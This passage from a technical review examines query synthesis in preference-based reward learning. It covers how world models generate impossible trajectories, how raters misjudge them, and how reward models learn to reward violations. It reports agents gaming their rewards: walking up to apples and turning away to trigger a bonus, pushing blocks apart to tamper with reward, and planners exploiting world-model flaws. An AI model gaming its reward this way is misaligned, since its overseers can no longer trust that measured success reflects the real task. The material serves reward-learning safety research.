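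ReQueST did well in all three. On the map, its reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained on real trajectories from the training environment misclassified every unsafe state, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on realism, and found a different best value in each test.

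| Test | Model behind the queries | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Learned from pictures of all ten digits, no dynamics | Intermediate |
| Map | Written by hand | 0 |
| Car Racing | Learned from random driving | ∞ (shooting) |

In the map experiment, Reddy and colleagues tried only λ = 0 and λ = ∞. They describe it as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should succeed and λ = ∞ should fail, because a single step that obeys the dynamics cannot get near the trap. Since the set-up made this result predictable, it doesn't show how much realism a system needs when its dynamics are learned.

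In the digit test, a low λ allowed odd pictures, some of which helped. The queries for uncertainty looked ambiguous but coherent, like a digit halfway between two others. The queries for novelty looked grainy and clustered around a few digits. They helped at first, but once the reward model had enough labels, it did better without them. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since the queries showed the same digits again even though the novelty formula placed them far from the labelled data. The experiment thus measured a case in which an acquisition function rewarded something uninformative, although the only harm was wasted labels.

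### Car Racing, where the queries were unreadable

The general form of ReQueST failed in Car Racing, where Reddy and colleagues report that the optimisation led to "incomprehensible query trajectories" even when λ was high. They don't say how many trajectories they examined or what made them incomprehensible. The failure at high λ fits the earlier calculation, in which no finite λ stops the optimiser from departing from the model.

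Raising the penalty had not worked, so the researchers fixed the starting state and restricted the optimiser to blends of the world model's own predictions, which made the queries easier to understand. When they compared settings, the strictest one, shooting, produced the best driver.

The paper also shows queries from the two extremes. With shooting, the query for high reward showed the car driving down the road and taking a turn, and the query for low reward showed it leaving the road as fast as possible. With λ at zero, most queries showed similar behaviour but looked less realistic and optimised the acquisition function more aggressively. The exception was the query for novelty, in which the car stood still with shooting but drove towards the white void at the edge of the map with λ at zero.

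Reddy and colleagues give two reasons why realistic queries worked better in Car Racing. The training and test conditions are similar, so unrealistic states help less, and unrealistic queries can be hard for the user to interpret. The second reason matters when people answer the queries, but it doesn't explain this result well because the user was a program. If unrealistic queries led to worse driving in the experiment, either they used labels on states the car would never reach, or the program labelled them wrongly.

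### Why a program is never confused

A simulated rater usually has information that a person lacks. On the map, it receives the agent's exact coordinates, so it doesn't have to interpret an image and can label an impossible jump correctly from its endpoint alone. It also answers every question without delay and applies the same standard even after a run of bizarre clips.

Synthesised images have no true coordinates behind them, so their labels must come from another source. For digits, Reddy and colleagues used a classifier that compares the new picture with the most similar labelled ones and returns a digit for any picture, even a grainy smear. For Car Racing, the simulated user was a reward model trained on a large number of expert and random drives in the real game, according to Kazantzidis and colleagues, who later repeated ReQueST with a real person instead. Such a model can be wrong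 about a hallucinated road without the data showing the error, whereas a person would have pressed a button to skip the question.

The λ results in Car Racing probably understate how much trouble unreadable queries cause people, because the experiments measure how well a program can learn from another program's labels on strange pictures.

### When real trajectories are just as good

Synthesis is also worth its risks only if it works better than asking about real behaviour. In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues evaluate their reward models under the training conditions instead of the altered test conditions. On the digit and map tasks, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real trajectories, and in some comparisons it did worse. If the agent will meet only situations found in the training environment, labels on those situations are the most useful ones.

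Car Racing is an exception, since ReQueST still performed best there even though the training and test conditions are identical. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the poor variety of the real trajectories, which seldom showed the car in an unsafe state. To support this, they removed each of the four acquisition functions in turn, and driving performance fell most without the low-reward queries, which show the car leaving the road. Synthesis thus seems to help by covering states that ordinary driving leaves out, and a method that covered them in some other way could do without the optimiser.

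### People as raters in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether any of these results would hold in a more complicated simulation, with people supplying all the data. The agent sees an arena from a first-person view. Two apples lie in the open and a third is behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off. In the other, the arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them determines the reward signal that an ordinary learning agent receives. An agent that pushes the blocks apart is tampering with its own reward, so touching them counts as unsafe.

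Recording trajectories for the world model took 160 person-hours. Labelling took only ten, eight of them for the 500 random clips and two for the 200 synthesised ones.

In the arena without walls, the resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. The conventional learning agent ate all three, but only after hundreds of falls. Counting from the first recording session, ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than the conventional agent, and all of its training falls were slips by the contractors who recorded the trajectories. With the red blocks, only ReQueST could do the task, because the conventional agent pushed the blocks apart.

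The experiment by Rahtz and colleagues is the best evidence that query synthesis can work with people and a learned world model. It doesn't show how much the optimised queries contributed, because none of the comparisons leaves out the 200 optimised clips. When the team trained reward models on fractions of the full set, random and optimised clips together, performance levelled off after about 250 clips.

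### Blocks that were not there

The world model has to fill in whatever a clip's first frame does not show, so it misplaced red blocks that were out of view. Rahtz and colleagues solved this by restricting where the agent starts. It can start in any of four corners in the version without walls, but in the version with blocks it starts in one of two places from which it faces the centre of the arena and can see the blocks in the first frame.

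The remedy worked for the researchers' purposes, but it requires control over where episodes begin. No one can arrange for every hazard to be in view when a delivery robot sets off. Because of the remedy, the published results also come from an environment where the researchers had already removed one known source of false queries.

The harm from such an error depends on whether the world model is used to generate queries or to plan. In the real arena, the blocks appear at random positions on a semicircle around the button. If the model puts an unseen block there, the clip is wrong about this episode but shows a situation that could have occurred, so a rater who marks the agent down for approaching the block still gives a correct label. The same error is much more harmful in planning, where the agent may steer around an imaginary block and into a real one.

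### Learning about falls without seeing one

The contractors' occasional falls were a problem for the argument that ReQueST is safe, because the main world model was trained on recordings of accidents that the method is meant to make unnecessary. Rahtz and colleagues therefore removed every trajectory with an unsafe state, trained a new world model, collected new labels on its clips and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as the earlier ones, both in the arena without walls and in the one with blocks.

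This success did not depend on the world model generating a realistic fall, which it could only guess at because it had never seen one. The raters were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, and the safe recordings contained plenty of frames near the edge. The reward model could learn to avoid the edge from these frames even if everything the world model generated beyond it was nonsense.

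Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies to some extent on such nearly unsafe states. Their counterexample is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the only difference between safe and unsafe is whether the gripper opens. For a task like that, a world model trained only on safe data would have to generate the accident without any examples of one, and the experiment did not test whether people could give useful labels to such generated accidents.

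### What went wrong in the simulator

Rahtz and colleagues publish sets of 300-step rollouts next to the real frames for the same actions, and state that they did not select them for quality. The scenes stay coherent for long stretches, and in one example the model correctly predicts that the gate opens when the agent steps on the button. But the actions come from contractors' recordings, so the rollouts only show how accurate the model is on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. They don't test it on action sequences that an optimiser has tuned against it.

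In the simulator, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved around, and long rollouts sometimes lost all coherence. These faults affected the raters as well as the agent. The instructions to contractors treated them as a normal part of the job. Raters were to give a clip a zero if it became so blurred that they could not tell what was happening. If an apple vanished and then reappeared as the agent backed away, they were to treat it as a new apple. If they were unsure about a partly visible apple, they were to treat it as absent.

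These rules let the work continue, but they also hid the bad queries. An unreadable frame entered the training data with a score of zero, the same score as a clear view with no apples in it, such as a blank wall. Later analysis of the scores could not separate the two.

The reward models also had faults. In rare cases, they failed to respond to an apple in plain view. More often, the predicted reward flickered as the apples did, or failed to rise steadily as the agent approached one. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the world model's poor images were the main cause, but they add that inconsistent scoring by people could explain the faults equally well, and they make no firm recommendation.

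A vanishing apple was especially problematic because of how the agent was rewarded for eating. The raters scored closeness to an apple, so an agent that maximised the scores would have walked up to one and stayed there. To make it eat, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply within 15 steps, as happens when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The agent learned to exploit this by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning away. An apple that disappears because of an error in the world model produces the same pattern, so in principle it could trigger the bonus too, though Rahtz and colleagues do not report that it did.

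They had hoped that people could check an agent before its release by watching it in a learned simulator. They write that the simulator would have to stay coherent over a whole episode of up to 900 steps and match the real environment closely, and theirs did neither. They ended up choosing the settings of their reward models by how well the agent did in the real environment, which they admit nobody could do with a dangerous task.

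More data would help only up to a point. In a separate trial, world models trained on up to 100,000 trajectories still had these faults to some extent. The paper attributes them to the model's design, which dates from 2022. Video models have improved much since then, so the shimmering apples are a poor guide to what a rater would see today. However, the experiment has not been repeated with a current model and optimised queries.

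### Later systems and their imaginary raters

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, by Liu and colleagues, describes MoP-RL, a system that takes its queries from the agent's own planning. It plans with the cross-entropy method, keeps some of the trajectories from every round and picks the pairs whose comparison should reveal most about the reward. Trajectories improve over the rounds, so the two clips in a pair are less likely to look alike. Many of the queries have also been through little optimisation, which should limit model exploitation. But the planner adds a bonus for states that the agent has rarely visited, where a learned model is often least accurate.

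Liu and colleagues describe MoP-RL as a way to show people planned behaviour, but in their experiments a program that makes no mistakes supplied all the preferences, which they list as a limitation. In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 practice runs in the environment, while PEBBLE, a well-known method without a world model, needed 200. When the agent saw the maze only as an image, MoP-RL succeeded in 4 of 16 attempts, or 11 of 16 if it began with ten demonstrations, and PEBBLE failed every time. The low success rate with images could be due to bad predictions, a bad reward model or both.

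The experiments do not measure how realistic the queries are, and their simulated rater would not have detected unrealistic ones. In the maze, the rater is a program that scores the agent's position. If the world model let the agent pass through a wall, the program would score that trajectory higher than a slower one that went around the wall. *RENEW* (2026) points out that a person who judges only success at the task may do the same.

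*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes another system, which deliberately gives up realism. For robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, the system turns recorded trajectories into lists of coordinates and prompts a language model to choose the better of two. The language model then writes an improved trajectory, which is added to the training data as the preferred trajectory in a new pair. A program checks that the invented trajectory has the right length and format, but nothing checks whether a robot arm could follow it.

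Tu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the trajectories only train a reward model, which scores each state separately, and are never used to learn dynamics or actions. Across eight tasks, their system did about as well overall as PEBBLE with a perfect simulated rater, and it did much worse without the invented trajectories. When they trained on the invented pairs alone, the agent improved quickly and then often became unstable. Because this setting has no world model to exploit and no person to confuse, the result is evidence only that physically impossible examples can be useful here if their final states are meaningful and their labels are right. Tu and colleagues do not report how many of the invented trajectories were impossible.

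### How many bad queries, and what do they cost?

Kazantzidis and colleagues came closest to counting impossible or unreadable queries, using clips of a person driving inside the learned simulator. Two people separately reviewed the same 600 pairs of 20-step clips from Car Racing, and each could skip a pair that was unclear. Both skipped the same 172 pairs (29%). For another 38, one person skipped and the other answered, so at least one person skipped 35% of the pairs.

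The raters skipped pairs because of hallucinations, but also when the clips were hard to compare, for example when one car was leaving the road and the other was returning to it. If all 172 joint skips had been due to a faulty clip, and faults occurred independently, about 16% of the clips would have been faulty, leaving about 71% of pairs with two clean clips (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.71). The true share of clips that both raters found too distorted to judge must have been lower, but the share with some error may well have been higher, because people can only skip errors they notice.

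In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues had to raise the number of pairs from 500 to as many as 1,500, partly because more hallucinations led to more skips. All these figures describe behaviour that a person chose. An optimiser that searches for high scores could find the faulty regions more often, but no experiment has compared the number of faults in human-driven and optimised clips from the same world model.

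Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the results of using optimised and human-driven clips as queries in Car Racing. In their version of ReQueST, a person labelled the optimised clips. Average driving scores were lower with optimised clips at every number of labels, though the difference between the best models was only weakly significant (p = 0.06, with ten test drives each), and the cars left the road about equally often. The optimised clips were also less varied, with a diversity score of 14, compared with 26 for the human-driven clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the gap to the driver's understanding of the task and wider exploration, not to errors in the world model.

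The most certain drawback is the time required. Each 50-step query took more than three minutes to optimise, so the rater waited about four hours for the 75 queries used for the best ReQueST model, on top of the time spent labelling. If a query is unreadable, those minutes are lost, whereas skipping a human-driven clip loses only a few seconds.

A wrong label can do more harm than a skipped one. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by deliberately changing people's answers. When they altered 60% of the answers for pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, their own method performed only slightly worse, because it gives less weight to preferences unrelated to safety. For pairs in which at least one car did something unsafe, the method tolerated errors in up to about 10% of the answers and broke down beyond 15%. These errors were random, whereas a flaw in a world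 model would tend to mislead raters in the same direction each time, so the thresholds may be too high for labels on hallucinated behaviour.

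## What do human raters make of an impossible trajectory?

Suppose a rater watches a clip in which a car drives straight through a barrier. The picture may be too garbled for them to tell what is happening. If they can follow it, they may notice that the barrier should have stopped the car and mark the clip down, or they may notice but ignore it because the question was how well the car drove. They may also not notice anything wrong.

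| Reaction | Label in a comparison | Label as a score |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the clip | A guess, a tie or a skip | A guess, or whatever the instructions prescribe |
| Sees the violation and rejects it | The other clip wins | Low |
| Sees it but judges only success | This clip wins if the violation helped | High if the violation helped |
| Does not notice | This clip wins if the violation helped | High if the violation helped |

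The last two rows are identical, so we cannot tell from the labels alone whether a rater missed the violation or ignored it. We also cannot tell from a low score whether the rater objected to the physics or to the driving.

### Pictures that nobody can read

One of the earliest attempts at query synthesis with people failed because the queries were unreadable. *Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used* (Lang and Baum, 1992) describes training a neural network on handwritten digits with an algorithm that composed its own images for people to label. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical image was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people labelled such images very inconsistently. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes many of the images as hybrid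 characters that contained no recognisable symbol.

The raters were not necessarily careless. Angluin and colleagues point out that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where one concept ends and another begins. An algorithm locating the boundary between two digits will keep generating queries near it. Reddy and colleagues' test avoided this problem because a program labelled the halfway digits.

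Later methods avoided the problem by choosing queries from real examples, either as they arrive or from a stored pool. Settles still sees promise in synthesis when the label comes from an experiment instead of a person. King and colleagues built a laboratory robot in 2004 that designed growth media for yeast mutants, mixed them and recorded whether the yeast grew. Its materials cost about a third as much as running the cheapest experiments would have. An impossible query can't produce a misleading label in such a system, because the robot must carry out the experiment to get a label.

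### The shortcut through the wall

*RENEW* uses two imagined routes through a maze to illustrate the problem of raters who judge only success. Both routes have the same start and goal, but one takes seven steps and the other takes three by clipping through a wall. A person asked which route is better at the task may choose the one through the wall, but the same person may choose the other when asked which is more physically realistic.

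A rater who picks the shortcut has not necessarily made a mistake. Suppose they want the agent to arrive quickly and value each step at −1. The totals are then −3 and −7, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(shortcut preferred) = exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−7)) ≈ 0.98

A careful rater would choose the impossible route almost every time. Hiring more raters would not help, because that choice correctly answers the question they are all asked.

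This argument has not been tested with people. A program that knew the true dynamics supplied all the labels in the paper's experiments. Some people would probably object to the wall without being asked, but the paper gives no estimate of how many.

The type of label also matters. In ReQueST, raters label every step, so they can mark the step through the wall as unsafe and the arrival at the goal as good. In a comparison, they give one answer for the whole route, so they must either reward the shortcut or penalise everything the agent did well.

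### How often do people notice?

Asking people whether a trajectory is realistic helps only if they can see the violation. *RENEW* targets coarse errors, such as objects passing through walls, which it says people recognise "immediately and effortlessly". It cites a large set of human ratings as evidence that people judge physical violations reliably.

Those ratings come from *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), for which 65 people cast 8,336 votes on videos from 14 generators. Each vote had eight labels, for a total of about 67,000 labels. Five of the eight concerned physical laws, such as whether objects fall properly or pass through each other.

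The study measured agreement between voters, not accuracy. Two voters' total scores for the same pair of videos gave the same winner 70% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. If each voter independently picks the truly better video with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 70% agreement implies a p of about 0.82. But voters also agree when they overlook the same violation. The totals also include picture quality and how well the video followed its instructions, so the 70% doesn't measure physical judgement alone.

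To measure raters' accuracy, researchers need clips with known answers. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made such clips in a game engine for *IntPhys 2*. In one scene, a ball rolls towards a brick and either changes course or passes through it. Three people rated the plausibility of each of 1,416 clips. The majority was right 96% of the time on the main set and 92% on a harder set with moving cameras and distracting objects. When the clips tested whether objects can pass through each other, as in the maze example, the majority was right 95 to 96% of the time.

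These figures are for three people voting together. If their errors were independent, 96% for the majority would correspond to about 89% for one person. Many reward-learning systems have only one rater per query. The conditions were also favourable, because the raters watched ten clips with no violations before they started and knew that later clips might contain errors.

People do much worse with the mistakes that video generators actually make. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) showed 16 untrained viewers an equal mix of real and generated clips. They selected only generated clips that contained a clear physical glitch, and told the viewers to call a clip realistic unless they saw one. The viewers called the faulty clips realistic less often than the real ones, but the gap was only 25 to 37 percentage points for third-person videos, depending on the generator. For first-person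 videos it was 48 to 62 points.

Since half of the clips were real, the share of correct answers is 50% plus half the gap, or 62 to 69% for third-person videos and 74 to 81% for first-person ones. Zhang and colleagues call this reliable detection. Thousands of judgements taken together do clearly separate real clips from faulty ones, but a reward model learns from individual labels, and many of those would be wrong. The researchers suspect that generators are worse at first-person scenes, which would make the errors easier to spot and may explain the better result for those videos.

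Suppose that 20 out of 100 synthesized queries are impossible, and that a rater with such accuracy accepts 90% of the possible ones and 60% of the impossible ones, a gap of 30 points. The rater rejects 8 of the 80 possible queries and 8 of the 20 impossible ones. Of the 84 queries left, 12 are impossible, so the impossible share falls only from 20% to 14%, and half of the rejected queries were possible.

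### Why violations escape attention

Generated errors are harder to see than a ball going through a brick. *WorldPhy* (2026), which evaluates generated videos of robots, notes that a violation can be brief and take up only a small part of the frame. A video can also look realistic in every frame and still show an impossible sequence of events. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, describe a generated video like this, in which somebody lowers a burning match into a glass of water. When the flame touches the water, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it.

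Motamed and colleagues compared eight video generators with filmed experiments and found no significant correlation between how realistic the videos looked and how well they followed physics. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the realism, so the study did not test human perception. But the result suggests that a better-looking world model will not necessarily produce fewer impossible queries, and its videos may lack the smears and flicker that would have helped the rater spot them.

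What people notice also depends on what they are looking for. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, half of them AI-generated. The viewers only had to describe what happened in the first 20 clips, then had to decide whether each of the next 20 was AI-generated.

In one generated clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while a stick on a nearby apparatus turns into two. Viewers who were going to describe the clip looked mostly at the balloon, while viewers checking whether it was AI-generated looked around more and paid more attention to the faulty apparatus. This is only one clip, but it is worrying because a rater who scores an agent's success has good reason to watch the main event.

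Even when looking for signs of AI, the viewers were right only 66% of the time, or 71% for the clips of physics experiments. These figures understate their ability to spot violations, because mistaking a generated clip for a real one counted as an error even if the clip had no visible flaw. But they also mistook about a third of the real clips for generated ones. A suspicious rater may therefore reject the strange but possible behaviour that query synthesis is meant to find.

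None of these clips came from an optimiser searching for a high acquisition score. Rahtz and colleagues and Kazantzidis and colleagues did show people optimised clips, but they did not measure how often the raters missed an error. Optimisation could make errors easier to see if it exploits gross failures of the world model. It could also make them harder to see, because once a reward model has learned from raters who mark down visible violations, a search for high predicted reward will tend to favour the violations those raters overlook. Both possibilities are inferences, and both could occur in the same system.

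### Asking about realism separately

The simplest change to the interface is to ask raters both whether the agent succeeded and whether the clip is realistic. A rater who saw the agent go through the wall but ignored it would mark the clip unrealistic, while a rater who missed it would not. From these answers, the researchers would know whether they needed better instructions or better detection.

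People who evaluate video generators already score physics separately from instruction following. *WorldPhy* uses six yes-or-no scores for physics and a seventh for whether the video follows its instruction. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) uses scales from 1 to 5, so that a slightly wrong path and an object flying upwards get different scores. It also gives raters a description of what should happen. For example, the description says that a ball rolls across a table, reaches the edge and falls off, rather than just that it rolls across the table, so the rater has something definite to check.

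Lin and colleagues also took precautions against fatigue and carelessness. They gave their 459 raters a short training module, had each rate about 13 videos, and discarded low-quality annotations. When they split the remaining annotations in half, the two halves produced nearly the same ranking of the eight generators. This suggests that the average ratings of the generators are reliable, but it doesn't show that the rating of any one clip is right.

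Rechecking doubtful clips may improve single ratings. In *WorldPhy*, four annotators with robotics experience scored about 2,000 videos, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then wrote a reason for each violation they had marked. If it could not find a reason, the annotators reassessed the video. This catches false alarms but not missed violations, since the model explained only the violations the annotators had marked.

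### "Cannot tell"

A skip button keeps guesses out of the training data, and Kazantzidis and colleagues' raters used theirs often. The standard label set that *RENEW* describes has a tie but no way to abstain. A tie is a poor substitute for skipping because it trains the reward model to treat the two clips as equally good, when the rater only meant that they couldn't tell. A skipped pair adds no penalty and gives the reward model no training signal.

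Abstention is also useful when the rater can clearly see what is wrong. A forced choice between two impossible clips may only record which impossibility bothered the rater less. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows three generated videos of the same scene, all with badly rendered limb movements, and observes that annotators struggle to pick a winner, though it does not measure how often this happens. It uses a real video as the winner instead, which works for training a video generator but not for a query about behaviour that nobody has recorded.

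Lang and Baum's failure led Angluin and colleagues to study mathematically how much an honest "I don't know" helps a learner. Their learner must identify a yes-or-no rule exactly by asking questions, and an adversary chooses a limited set of questions that will not get a proper answer. Those questions get "I don't know" in one version of the problem and a possibly wrong answer in the other.

If a learner can efficiently identify a class of rules despite wrong answers, it can also do so despite answers of "I don't know". It replaces each "I don't know" with a guess, which is at worst a wrong answer. Angluin and colleagues left open whether the converse is true, but they found a class of rules for which wrong answers can require far more questions. Repeating a question does not help, because it always gets the same answer. Likewise, showing a clip to more raters would not help if every rater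 overlooks its flaw.

The theorems are about exact yes-or-no rules, so they support a "cannot tell" button only by analogy. In one version of the theory, the learner may classify unanswered cases either way, on the grounds that it doesn't matter whether a blur between a 5 and a 7 is called a 5. This reasoning is less convincing for a reward model, because an agent that plans in the same world model may encounter the same unreadable frames, and the reward model will assign them some value.

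### Errors that the pictures do not contain

A video clip usually shows a trajectory's states but not its actions. If the agent steers left and the world model makes the car go right, the rater sees an ordinary right turn. Looking more closely or being asked about realism wouldn't help the rater find the error, because nothing in the clip itself is impossible. The rater would also need to see the agent's steering.

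The voters in Li and colleagues' study could catch the equivalent error because they knew the instruction. If the text asked for a left turn and the car turned right, they deducted points, even if the turn obeyed every physical law. For a car, an arrow on the screen could serve the same purpose. Commands to a seven-joint robot arm would be much harder to read, and none of the experiments described here tested whether showing the actions improves people's judgements. Even a rater who saw every action could not have caught the misplaced red blocks in Rahtz and colleagues' arena, because a block could really have stood there.

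## What does a reward model learn from behaviour that could not happen?

However raters judge an impossible trajectory, their label is added to the training data like any other. How much harm it does depends largely on whether the reward model scores single states, transitions between states, or whole trajectories.

### States, transitions and trajectories

When the reward model and the rater both judge each state separately, a label changes the predicted reward for that state and similar ones, regardless of the path that led there. If a simulated car teleports into a ditch and the rater marks the ditch as unsafe, the reward model learns something true, because real cars can end up in ditches. This is why the impossible jumps in Reddy and colleagues' map test did no harm. *Dream to Remember* (2026) still uses this type of reward. A robot policy practises inside a world model while a small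 classifier decides, from each imagined state alone, whether the task is done.

A reward model can learn correctly from impossible behaviour only if the state being labelled is reachable and the label depends only on that state. A conscientious rater can violate the second condition. If a car flies into a parking space and the rater gives the last frame a low rating because cars can't fly, the reward model learns that parking there is bad. Comparisons between clips routinely violate it, because training credits every state in the preferred clip, including any in which the agent is inside a wall.

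A reward for transitions, R(s, a, s′), can reward the violation itself, because the step through the wall is one of its inputs. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a small example from a text adventure in which a language model served as the world model. When the player tried to dance in a closet, the model generated a reply that dancing was impossible there, then awarded ten points. The program choosing the moves took this as evidence that amusing actions earn points, and tried singing next. No rater was involved, but a reward model could similarly extend reward from one impossible action to others like it.

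Some transition rewards avoid this. *AcceRL* (2026) defines the reward for a step as M(s′) − M(s), where M is the estimated probability of success in a state. Over a whole rollout the intermediate terms cancel, leaving M at the end minus M at the start. A route through the wall therefore earns the same total reward as a route around it, with no bonus or penalty for the violation. However, a discount factor below 1 favours the route that arrives sooner.

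When a reward covers a whole trajectory, a brief error can determine it. *WMPO* (2025) counts an imagined attempt as a success if any short clip scores above a threshold. If each failed attempt contained 45 clips, and each clip had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 36% of failed attempts would count as successes. Overlapping clips share errors, so the true figure for random attempts would be lower, but optimisation favours the failed attempts that are scored as successes.

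### The maze pair, worked through

The two maze routes from *RENEW* show how a reward model can learn to reward a violation. Each route is described by its number of steps and its number of wall contacts, so the shortcut through the wall is (3, 1) and the detour is (7, 0). The reward is a weighted sum of these two numbers, and both weights start at zero. The rater prefers the shortcut because they care only about speed.

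With zero weights, the Bradley-Terry formula gives each route a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

(1 − P) × (preferred route − other route) = 0.5 × (3 − 7, 1 − 0) = (−2, +0.5)

where P is the predicted probability of the choice that the rater made. One gradient step of size 1 turns these numbers into the new weights. The −2 per step is what the rater meant. The +0.5 per wall contact is an accident, which arises because the winning route touched a wall and the losing one did not.

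An agent that plans with this reward in the same flawed world model heads for the wall, because the shortcut scores 3 × (−2) + 0.5 = −5.5 and the detour scores −14. The real wall is solid, so the agent pushes against it and stays where it is. When the agent plans again, the model still predicts that two more steps will take it through the wall to the goal, for a score of −3.5. Going round needs at least six steps and scores −12 or less, so the agent keeps pushing.

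The world model alone would cause this, even if the contact weight were zero. The contact weight causes a separate error that remains after the world model is repaired, because that error is in the reward. Suppose the agent's world model now treats walls as solid, but the agent plans only five steps ahead, too few to reach the goal. Every plan takes five steps and incurs the same −10 penalty, so only the contacts distinguish one plan from another. Walking to the wall and pushing it four times scores −10 + 2 = −8, which beats the −10 for five steps along the detour.

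A later comparison may or may not correct it. Each row below starts from the weights (−2, +0.5) and takes one more gradient step of size 1.

| What the rater compares | Preferred | Weight per step | Weight per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stuck at the wall (20 steps, 19 contacts) with the detour | Detour | −2 | +0.5 |
| The original pair again, now judged for realism | Detour | +2 | −0.5 |
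| Two seven-step routes, one of which brushes a wall once | The clean route | −2 | −0.12 |

Showing the rater what went wrong in reality has almost no effect. The reward model already scores the stuck agent at −30.5 and the detour at −14, so it predicts the rater's answer almost perfectly and the gradient vanishes. Reversing the label on the original pair changes the weights, but the agent then earns 2 points for every step it wastes, because steps and contacts still vary together in that pair. Only the comparison in which the contacts alone differ corrects the right weight. Even then, an agent planning in the unrepaired world model would choose the shortcut, which scores −6.12 there, over the detour, which scores −14.

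This result is calculated from a toy reward with two features, not measured. A neural network can assign credit to many more features, including visual glitches that happen to accompany a violation.

### Harm from correct labels

Impossible queries can do harm even if every label is right. At the least, they waste the person's time, because a correct label on a state the agent can never reach teaches it nothing about the states it can reach.

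A reward model can also be used on images that differ from those it was trained on. If it learns from a simulator's smeared and flickering frames and then scores real camera footage, its inputs have changed even though the task has not. In robotics, the mismatch usually runs the other way, since systems such as *WMPO* train the reward model on real clips and apply it to generated ones.

In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a success classifier on videos from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It correctly judged 468 of 500 new videos from the simulator. They then used it to reward a robot policy training in a learned world model, and replayed the policy's actions in the simulator to see whether they would have succeeded there. The classifier's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights successes and failures equally, works out at 93% on the simulator's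 own videos. On the same measure, for one bowl-placing task in an ordinary world model, its rewards' agreement with the replays was 63% at the start of training and 80% after 50 rounds.

The drop combines two errors, since the world model may show the wrong outcome and the classifier may misread an unfamiliar frame. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, removed the second error by training a separate reward model for each kind of input. Each model had to pick which of five short action sequences would do best when run in LIBERO. A reward model that saw only the first image, the instruction and the actions chose correctly 30% of the time. Adding imagined video raised this to 33%, and adding video of the actual execution raised it to 51%. The imagined video was familiar to the model that used it but contained little information about what would happen.

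The last harm is that the planner can exploit the same errors as the queries. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use a world model to propose, label, filter or rehearse behaviour, and identifies model exploitation as the way they fail. ReQueST is exposed to this because it plans in the same world model that produced its queries. If a rater approves of a car that reached the goal through a simulated barrier, the planner can later find the same gap. Any check inside that world model will confirm the plan. A second world model would help only where its errors differ, and models trained on the same recordings tend to have the same errors.

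Training a world model and a reward model on the same data can still produce better policies. For each of their four real-robot tasks, Liu and colleagues used the same 80 recorded attempts for both the world model and the success classifier. Policies trained this way in their improved world model succeeded in 51% of real trials, compared with 31% before the training and 39% for policies trained in the ordinary world model. Using one world model both to generate the reward model's training frames and to plan also means that the reward model is applied to the same kinds of frames it was trained on. If raters give blurred frames a zero, as Rahtz and colleagues instructed theirs to do, the low reward discourages the planner from entering regions where the simulation breaks down.

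### Failures that look like successes

A success detector can judge a video correctly and still give the wrong reward when the video shows something the actions would not have caused. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, includes a case in which a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The generated video shows a successful lift, even though the instruction given to the video model specified the failure. The video has no visible flaw, so neither a detector nor a person could have told from it that the real lift failed.

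To measure how often world models predict success for actions that fail, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. They ran the altered actions in the simulator and kept 484 that definitely failed. A world model that also predicts how well a task will go gave 80% of these failures a value above 0.5. Its average value for successful actions was only 0.003 higher than for failing ones. In a related test on a real robot arm, the predicted outcome was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure for 27 of 30 failing action sequences.

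Further training on such failures cut the 80% figure to 30%. It also improved the model's overall ability to tell successes from failures, but raised the share of successful actions that the model marked as failures from 31% to 38%. On another group of tasks, only 2.5% of failures received a high value, but 99% of successes received a low value too. A reward model can therefore become less optimistic without becoming better at recognising success.

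People can see some of these errors. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered recorded robot movements in 160 cases, used a world model to generate videos of the results, and asked three people to inspect them. In 48% of the videos, a majority of the three found a physically implausible interaction, such as an object rising after the gripper had missed it. Training the world model against a learned detector of such defects reduced the rate to 6%. The alterations were not optimised for any score, so a world model can fail at the 48% rate on unfamiliar actions even without a search for its mistakes.

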